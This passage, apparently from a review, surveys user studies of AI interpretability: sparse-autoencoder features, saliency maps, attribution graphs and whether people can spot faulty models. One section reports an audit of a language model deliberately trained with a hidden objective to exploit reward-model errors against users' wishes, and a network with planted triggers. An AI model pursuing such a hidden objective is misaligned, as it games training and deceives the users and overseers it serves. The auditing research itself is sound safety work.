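$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\|e - \hat{e}\|^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \lambda \underbrace{R(z)}_{\text{sparsity penalty}},$$

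where $R(z)$ is often the sum of the feature strengths and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ strongest features. In Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, one autoencoder expanded 384 numbers per patch into 12,288 features and used at most 100 of them at a time.

Training rewards features that accurately reconstruct the network's activity with only a few active at a time. The objective does not include whether people can recognise those features. Researchers hope that they will, but Chiaburu and colleagues argue that sparse, accurate reconstruction does not guarantee it.

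The sparsity penalty can produce features that look simpler than they are. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using the example of a language model's feature for words that start with S. Suppose the word "short" activates this feature with strength 3 and a separate "short" feature with strength 4, and the two features have perpendicular directions. The penalty counts 3 + 4 = 7. A single feature pointing in the combined direction could represent the same activity with strength $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that also contains the information about the first letter, and the S feature does not activate for that word.

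In feature absorption, a feature that appears general fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. A person who sees "sun", "sea" and "sand" among a feature's strongest examples will label it "starts with S", and cannot tell from those examples that "short" is an exception. In a related problem, feature splitting, a concept such as mathematics breaks up into separate features for algebra, geometry and so on. Someone inspecting these features could wrongly conclude that the model has no general concept of mathematics.

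### Naming a feature and predicting its response

People find sparse-autoencoder features easier to interpret than a network's own units. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, 16 students with no special knowledge of the field looked at visualisations of both, without knowing which was which, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. They rated the autoencoder's features higher in every layer, and the researchers' own ratings agreed.

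Ratings were generally lower for the middle layers than for the early and late ones. Some middle-layer features seemed to respond to the narrow space between two objects, or to vanishing points, where parallel lines appear to meet. These are hard to recognise from a few photographs and to describe in words.

A "yes" shows that a person sees a pattern in the examples, but not that the feature will respond to that pattern in other images. Chiaburu and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict responses to new images. Participants saw five bird photographs, each divided into a grid of 16 squares, with a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each square for how strongly a feature had responded. They described what the feature responded to, then filled in the 16 scores for each of ten new photographs, five that activated the feature strongly and five random ones.

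The survey covered two features, one for tree branches and one for water. Most participants identified both. Predicting the scores was harder, as the correlations between predicted and actual scores show:

| Feature | People, on average | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Water | 0.63 | 0.88 |

The language model, Gemma, received only written captions of the squares, not the photographs. People's scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.31 for water. So people can agree that a feature responds to water and still disagree about where in a photograph it will respond and how strongly. One participant could see the difference between scores of 0 and 1 but not between 1 and 2.

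These averages probably overstate how well people do. The researchers removed 5 of the 21 participants because their descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know", but such a survey should also measure how often people fail to see a pattern. The two features were also among the most strongly activated of the 12,288 and may have been unusually easy. Gemma's average score across 200 features of the same autoencoder was only 0.35, although on a finer scale.

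The researchers ran the survey to find out whether a language model could stand in for people when thousands of features need testing. Across 14 of the photographs, Gemma's scores correlated with people's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is encouraging, but the interval is too wide to show whether the agreement is slight or strong.

Other automatic measures are no substitute either. Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and image collection. All the autoencoders reconstructed the network's activity well, accounting for 89% to 99% of its variation, but Gemma's average prediction scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Neither these scores nor a separate measure of the similarity among a feature's images correlated strongly with the standard measures of autoencoder quality.

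### Agreement on a label

For text features, researchers have compared automatic judgments with experts' judgments. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes three descriptions of each feature in a language model: what activates it, what it makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. For instance, a feature might respond to words about cats and make words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely.

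Two researchers experienced with sparse autoencoders rated the third kind of description for 40 features, without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. Their ratings correlated at 0.81 and 0.78 with the scores of a language model used as a judge. Their decisions on whether a description was good enough matched the model's for 95.0% and 92.5% of the features.

This is good evidence that the automatic judge uses standards similar to the experts'. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are true, because people and language models can draw the same wrong conclusion from the same examples. Suppose the strongest examples for a feature are ten photographs of ducks on rippling lakes. Everyone may call it a water feature, although it responds to wavy grey lines and would respond just as strongly to a corrugated roof. If the collection has no pictures of such roofs, adding annotators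 will only increase agreement on the wrong description.

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) described what they called an interpretability illusion in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron could seem to share one simple pattern, but sentences from another collection of texts suggested a different pattern for the same neuron. Showing only the strongest examples adds to the problem. In the SAEfarer sessions, a feature that seemed to be about the Space Shuttle also responded to the word "shuttled".

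A better test is to use the label to make predictions that could fail. In the system by Liu and colleagues, a language model writes some texts that should activate the feature if the label is right, and others that are close in meaning but shouldn't. Let $A$ be the share of the first group that does activate the feature and $B$ the share of the second group that doesn't. The score is

$$S = \frac{2AB}{A + B}.$$

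A feature that responds to all pets might be labeled "cats". Every text about cats would activate it, so $A = 1$. But if eight of the ten near misses mention dogs or rabbits and activate it too, $B = 0.2$ and the score is only 0.33. The strongest examples alone might not have exposed the mistake. The test still depends on which near misses the language model generates.

A correct description of what activates a feature also doesn't establish what the feature does. Liu and colleagues compared what activated each feature with what it promoted, and the two differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features that had reliable descriptions of both. A developer who finds a feature that hospital tags activate would still have to switch it off to see whether the diagnosis changes.

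*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used internal features to find and switch off spurious signals in this way. It identified a feature for bird feeders that contributed to the answer "hummingbird", one for graffiti that contributed to "freight car", and one for eucalyptus that contributed to "koala". But the researchers had chosen seven classes already known for such associations, so, like the workers in the border experiment, they knew there was something to find.

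### Different actions on the same tracks

Even if a feature's label is true, a reviewer must still decide whether the feature suits the task. If the snippets differ from the photograph, the network may have misidentified what the photograph shows, or it may have learned a useful general rule. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people can distinguish these two cases.

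The 33 participants judged an AI system that supposedly classified photographs of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. In each of 60 trials, they saw a photograph with the system's decision and said whether they agreed. Then they saw a heatmap over the person and five snippets described as what the AI had seen, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. Müller had selected the snippets by hand to create five conditions. For a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, the conditions were as follows, with average ratings across all photographs:

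| Condition | The five snippets show | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing different things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking on, beside or away from tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Müller expected people to rate the generalisation as highly as the precise match and higher than the wrong action. A network that has learned "person on tracks" should also recognise the danger when someone kneels there, whereas one that treats every person on the tracks as standing gets the action wrong. But participants rated the generalisation eight points below the precise match and about the same as the wrong action. All other differences between conditions were significant.

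So people noticed when the position relative to the tracks was wrong in the snippets, but gave no credit for a sensible generalisation. They may have overlooked the actions, because when they had to name what the AI had seen, they mentioned an action in only 37% of their labels for generalisations and 35% for wrong actions, but the relation to the tracks in more than 90% of both.

Participants also seem to have thought that good snippets should match the photograph and each other. Their comments on how varied the snippets were were almost always critical. The screen presented the snippets as what the AI had seen, which encouraged this view. If the photograph shows someone walking and the snippets show people standing, sitting and walking, a person who takes that description literally will find the explanation inaccurate. Müller suggests telling people that generalisation is desirable, or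 adding a verbal label such as "being on tracks", but the experiment tested neither.

Whether participants agreed with the decision affected the ratings even more than the snippets did. Averaged over the five conditions, the AI received about 70 points when they agreed and 29 when they didn't. With irrelevant snippets, such as pictures of people's jeans, it still received about 47 points for decisions that participants accepted, compared with 37 for decisions they rejected when the snippets were precise. Participants were free to weigh the decision and the snippets as they liked, so this was not a mistake. But a reviewer who weighs them the same way could easily approve a network that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons, as with the dog-breed networks.

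The ratings show what people prefer in an explanation. They do not measure how accurately people judge an AI or how often they would spot a faulty one, because no real AI was behind the photographs. The participants were also novices. Train drivers, who habitually watch what people are doing and where they are looking, might have responded differently to the actions.

### The same background in every picture

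That experiment varied an action, which can matter for danger. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, therefore added the background of the scene, which plainly should not matter. If a network relies on where a photograph was taken, the images that activate it similarly should show the same place, and a reviewer should treat this repetition as a warning.

Fifty-nine participants each completed 128 trials with another simulated AI. They saw a photograph of a person near railway tracks, the system's decision and five concept images. Four characteristics either stayed the same in all five images or matched the photograph in only two or three of them: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced, what they were doing, and the background. The experiment covered all 16 combinations. The average ratings, again from 0 to 100, were:

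| Characteristic | Same in all images | Varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

The first three differences were significant and were larger for more important characteristics. The difference for background was not significant (p = 0.10) and was in the opposite direction from the one expected of a wary reviewer. Forty participants rated repeated and varied backgrounds within five points of each other, 14 preferred repeated backgrounds, and five preferred varied ones, so the average was not the result of two large groups with opposite preferences.

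An instruction video had explained to participants, using dogs as an example, that concept images could be too similar, which raises doubts about whether the AI would recognise other images. Participants apparently did not apply this lesson to railway scenes, even though the repeated background was far more obvious than it would be with a real network. Real concept images might share only sunny weather or a rural setting. Since everyone saw the video, the experiment can't show whether ratings would have been different without it.

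In some combinations, participants preferred the repeated background, most clearly when the action stayed the same but the distance and direction varied (p < 0.001). Such images suggest that the network has learned the scene and the action but not the person's position relative to the tracks, so it may be using the background as a shortcut. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may want at least something to match. When distance, direction and action all matched, the background made no difference (p = 0.70).

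This preference needs to be confirmed in another experiment. The analysis had five factors, including agreement with the AI, so it tested 31 main effects and interactions. One or two would be expected to fall below p = 0.05 by chance, and the two most complex interactions involving the background were only just below it (p = 0.046 and 0.039). The more secure result is that participants did not significantly favour varied backgrounds in any of the combinations.

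Müller and Klausing think participants may have answered an easier question than the one they were asked, as Schuff and colleagues suggested about people reading coloured words. The participants may have judged how much each characteristic mattered for danger, rather than what the AI used, and ignored the background because it didn't matter for danger.

With a real network, even a careful reviewer could not be sure whether a repeated background means that the network depends on the location. If nearly all the dangerous scenes in a collection come from one station, any feature that responds to danger will bring up photographs of that station. The reviewer would have to test the network on other scenes to find out.

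### Searching for a planted trigger or a hidden goal

Other researchers have planted faults in networks and asked people to identify them from the network's internals or from synthetic images, rather than asking for ratings as the railway experiments did. Casper and colleagues (2023) trained an image network to give particular wrong answers whenever one of 12 triggers appeared, such as a small patch or a certain object. They used several methods to synthesise images that should reveal the triggers, and people then tried to pick each trigger from a list of options. Some methods helped much more than others. Picking from a list is easier than a real investigation, because someone who sees vague orange shapes can choose "carrot" even if they wouldn't have thought of carrots on their own.

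In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed these programs would rate highly, even if users would not want it. Four teams then did an open-ended investigation of the model without knowing this objective.

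The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data all discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only question the model and read its answers, failed to find it. The successful teams' methods included examining sparse-autoencoder features, searching the training data and prompting the model to give revealing answers.

The exercise shows that people can uncover a fault that nobody has described to them. Most of the experiments with saliency maps did not test this. But the exercise can't show how much the internal features contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. Measuring that would require comparing teams with the same data and model access, only some of which could see the features. The teams also investigated only one model, which had a hidden objective, so the exercise can't show how often teams would report a hidden objective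 in a model that had none.

Attribution graphs are diagrams meant to show how features work together, which looking at one feature at a time does not reveal. The nodes are features, and the connections are their estimated influence on one another. Researchers use these graphs to trace how a language model gets from a prompt to an answer. Like a saliency map, an attribution graph may look complete while leaving out something important.

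*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examined attribution graphs for autoencoders that keep only the $k$ strongest features at each layer. The usual graph is based on the assumption that an intervention changes the strengths of the selected features but not which features are selected. In five pairs of publicly available autoencoders, switching off one feature changed the selection at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A feature just below the cutoff can become active even though the usual graph predicts no change for it.

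Li's alternative adds the predicted changes to every feature's score and then selects the strongest features again. For one pair of autoencoders, this reduced the median error in the predicted feature strengths from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change gives 1. Yet when Li put the predicted strengths back into the language model, the more accurate ones were worse at predicting how the intervention would change the model's preference for the correct verb form. One reason is that the features that entered or left the selection, when translated back into the model's activity, produced a larger change than the one that had occurred in the model. A graph can therefore show correctly which features change and still mislead a reader about what the model will do.

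## Reviews that pool the studies and compare their measures

Most experiments test one task with a few kinds of map, so a single result rarely shows whether maps help in general. Reviewers can look for patterns across many experiments. The most relevant review here is Müller's systematic review of 68 user studies from 52 publications. It appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal's 2025 volume.

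To qualify, a study had to use maps that a real attribution method had computed for a real image network. It also had to measure people's performance, such as their accuracy or speed, and compare the maps with an alternative, such as no map, another explanation or guessing. Müller excluded studies of simulated AI systems, text or tables, and studies that only collected ratings. Müller set no minimum standard of quality, so studies with small samples or missing statistics could still qualify.

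At least 61.8% of the studies tested laypeople, and another 16.2% did not describe their participants, who were probably laypeople too. Only 8.8% tested experts in the subject of the images, and 5.9% tested AI experts. Everyday photographs were used in 69.1% of the studies, and Grad-CAM in 57.4%. The studies are therefore better evidence about crowd workers who look at photographs of familiar objects than about radiologists or auditors. Statistical analysis of performance was reported in 52.9% of the studies, including those that only mentioned whether a difference was significant.

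### What the percentages count

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared maps with a baseline without explanations:

| Outcome | Studies | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Maps helped | 26 | 55.3% |
| Maps made performance worse | 14 | 29.8% |
| Maps made no difference | 33 | 70.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can appear in several rows. For example, a study might find that maps improve accuracy but slow people down, or that they help with some images and not with others. The rows contain 73 entries for 47 studies, so at least 13 studies must have reported more than one outcome.

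These percentages count results without regard to their size, so a gain of two percentage points counts as much as a gain of 30, and a harm in one condition counts as much as a benefit across all the others. A null result may also mean that the experiment was too small. If maps had a modest benefit and each experiment had a 30% chance of detecting it, about 70% would report no effect. The table is enough to reject the claim that maps reliably help, but it can't show how much they help on average.

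### When the model is right and when it is wrong

The effect of the maps depended mainly on the task and on whether the model was right:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused task | Little help, sometimes harm | Maps often helped |
| Image-focused task | Maps sometimes helped | Little help, sometimes harm |

Benefits were more common in AI-focused tasks. One proposed reason is that people expect images that are easy for them to be easy for a network too, and a map can correct this assumption. Maps were indeed particularly helpful when a network misclassified a familiar object. They did not help when the network confused two similar classes, as with the foxes in Colin and colleagues' experiment, probably because the maps for right and wrong answers looked almost the same.

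In image-focused tasks, maps rarely improved classification, whether the images were easy or hard. In one study where people estimated the age of faces, distorted maps worked no worse than normal ones. Müller suggests that participants already knew where to look but not how to turn wrinkles into an age. Maps were more useful when the location itself was informative. Experienced chess players chose better moves with one kind of map but worse moves with two other kinds. People learning to distinguish similar classes also did better on a later test if their training had included maps.

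Only five studies support the image-focused half of the pattern. One is about medical diagnosis and four are about learning, though Müller elsewhere classifies two of the learning studies as AI-focused.

Maps could also produce this pattern without improving judgment, if they make people more suspicious in AI-focused tasks and more agreeable in image-focused ones. People also don't know in advance whether the model is right, so they can't consult maps only when maps help.

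### The evidence on detecting bias

Müller found the most consistent support for maps in tasks where people had to detect a bias or another fault, citing eight publications. But five of the eight had no separate group without maps, so they could not isolate what the maps added. These five were Sun and colleagues' interviews, Balayn and colleagues' work sessions, the border experiment, the 2020 dog-breed experiment, and Ribeiro and colleagues' original test.

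That leaves Colin and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies, a 2023 study by some of the same researchers, and the 2022 experiment on warnings, whose results Müller interprets differently from Adebayo's team. These studies support a narrower claim, close to Müller's conclusion, that maps can help people notice a fault that has a distinct place in the picture. The experiment with face-recognition networks, which appeared after the review, is consistent with this claim, since the bias had no location in the picture and people did not find it.

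### Better than what?

How helpful saliency maps seem depends heavily on what researchers compare them with. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three successive conditions. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map.

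The prediction and map together added six percentage points compared with no AI. The map added 0.8 points over the prediction alone, a difference that was not significant. Ud Din and colleagues still list this experiment among those with a positive effect on decisions, though they note that the map added nothing significant.

In Müller's review, the results varied with the comparison as follows:

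| Maps compared with | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Guessing | Maps better, but not in every condition |
| The model's confidence score | Mixed when researchers added maps to the score |
| Extended maps or other explanations | Maps worse in 76% of 25 studies |
| The model working alone | People with maps usually no better |

Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging whether maps help people. In one study, participants chose among four labels with names such as "class 1", so only the maps distinguished the options. Doing better than chance in that study is little evidence that maps would help people who see meaningful label names.

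Researchers often compare saliency maps with other explanations to present a new method, and they may choose a task that suits that method. The 76% figure therefore probably overstates how often maps would do worse in a neutral test.

### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Unlike Müller's counts, a meta-analysis can estimate the size of an effect. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) pooled experiments on classification tasks and found that people performed better with explained AI advice, but that the explanations were not the main reason. The journal version, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), likewise concludes that explanations add little to the benefit of the advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the published literature may overstate how useful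 explanations are.

Haag also found that the type of explanation made little difference, which seems to conflict with the poor record of saliency maps in Müller's direct comparisons. Studies designed to favour new methods could account for some of the conflict. Haag's analysis also covers explanations other than saliency maps and data other than images, and differences between experiments could hide a difference between types of explanation.

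Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, including studies published up to November 2025. Attribution methods featured in 37 of them. The results depended on what the researchers had measured:

| Measure | Studies that tested it explicitly | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 91% |
| Understandability | 33 | 76% |
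| Trust or confidence | 33 | 73% |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 68% |
| Protection against wrong AI advice | 6 | 33% |

The last row is the closest to the problem of detecting a faulty model, and it has by far the fewest studies. Both positive results came from systems designed to make doctors question the advice, for example by presenting opposing explanations. In one of the negative studies, clinicians followed the AI's advice in 86% of the cases where it was deliberately wrong. A positive result for trust is not necessarily good, because more trust in a faulty model is harmful.

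Most of the studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. One of these eight took place in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%, included an evaluation with people. The true share may be higher, because the count relied on keywords and Müller found that abstracts often don't mention user studies. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for bedside imaging. Fifteen did not mention explainability, and none tested whether explanations affected clinical decisions.

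### Three ways to choose the best map

To find out which kind of map is best, researchers can ask people for ratings, test people's performance, or compute a mathematical metric. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, did all three with the same maps. Their 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from only one of three methods (Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME).

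In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs of one class with their maps. They estimated what percentage of images in that class the network classified correctly, then predicted whether it would get each of six more photographs right. At the end, they rated their trust and satisfaction. The researchers also scored the maps on seven metrics of faithfulness, simplicity, stability and fit with the object.

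| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about the six photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which the method scored best | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Each approach produced a different result. Ratings of satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly. Participants with Grad-CAM estimated accuracy significantly better than both other groups, and predicted individual answers significantly better than those with LIME. But Guided Backpropagation did best on the metrics, including two of the three faithfulness metrics, even though its maps had hardly changed in the 2018 re-initialisation test.

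Grad-CAM's advantage was small, and because every group saw maps, the experiment can't show that any of the three helped. Someone who expected the network to be right about every photograph would be wrong as often as the network was. An error rate of 37% is better than that only if the network was wrong about more than 37% of the photographs.

Kares and colleagues then tested whether maps with better metric scores led to better estimates of accuracy. They tested each of the seven metrics separately for each method. Of these 21 tests, 12 were significant, but only five of those were in the expected direction. In the other seven, maps with better scores went with worse estimates.

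Two of the more promising metrics were deletion, a version of the common test that covers the highest-scoring pixels, and the share of the map's total score that lies inside a box around the object. Each was associated with better estimates for two of the three methods, but all these results come from only 12 classes. If the network happened to be easier to judge on classes where the maps fit the object well, a metric of that fit would appear to predict people's performance even if the maps had not helped. Such a metric would also give a low score to a faithful map of a spurious signal, as Mohseni and colleagues' benchmark does.

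### Highlights drawn by people

Ratings and performance can diverge even when the highlights come from people. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested this with questions about short passages of text. Some participants saw words highlighted by Integrated Gradients or a variant of LRP, both applied to the language model BERT. Others saw words that people in an earlier part of the study had highlighted to justify their own answers. All participants believed that the answers and highlights came from an AI.

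Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than those from either attribution method. The difference from Integrated Gradients was 1.2 points on a five-point scale. But human highlights were not significantly more helpful than simply marking the answer in the passage, and they did not improve people's judgments of whether the answers were correct:

| Highlighted in the passage | Correct judgments |
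|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.2% |
| Words chosen by Integrated Gradients | 80.8% |
| Words chosen by the LRP variant | 72.5% |
| Words chosen by people | 71.9% |
| Only the answer | 71.7% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but with about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The helpfulness ratings are more informative. The human highlights explained a person's answer and contained no information about how BERT works, so helpfulness ratings cannot show that an explanation is faithful. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people look for the words they would have highlighted themselves and judge the explanation by whether it matches.

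Across the groups that saw explanations, including some given written ones, participants made fewer correct judgments if they trusted the AI more (r = −0.38) or found the explanations more helpful (r = −0.26). The researchers had chosen questions for which half of the AI's answers were wrong, without telling participants, so a trusting participant was bound to do badly. People judged 95% of the right answers correctly but only 52% of the wrong ones.

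The correlation also does not show that trust caused the errors, because participants rated their trust after the last question. By then, those who had spotted several wrong answers had good reason to trust the AI less.
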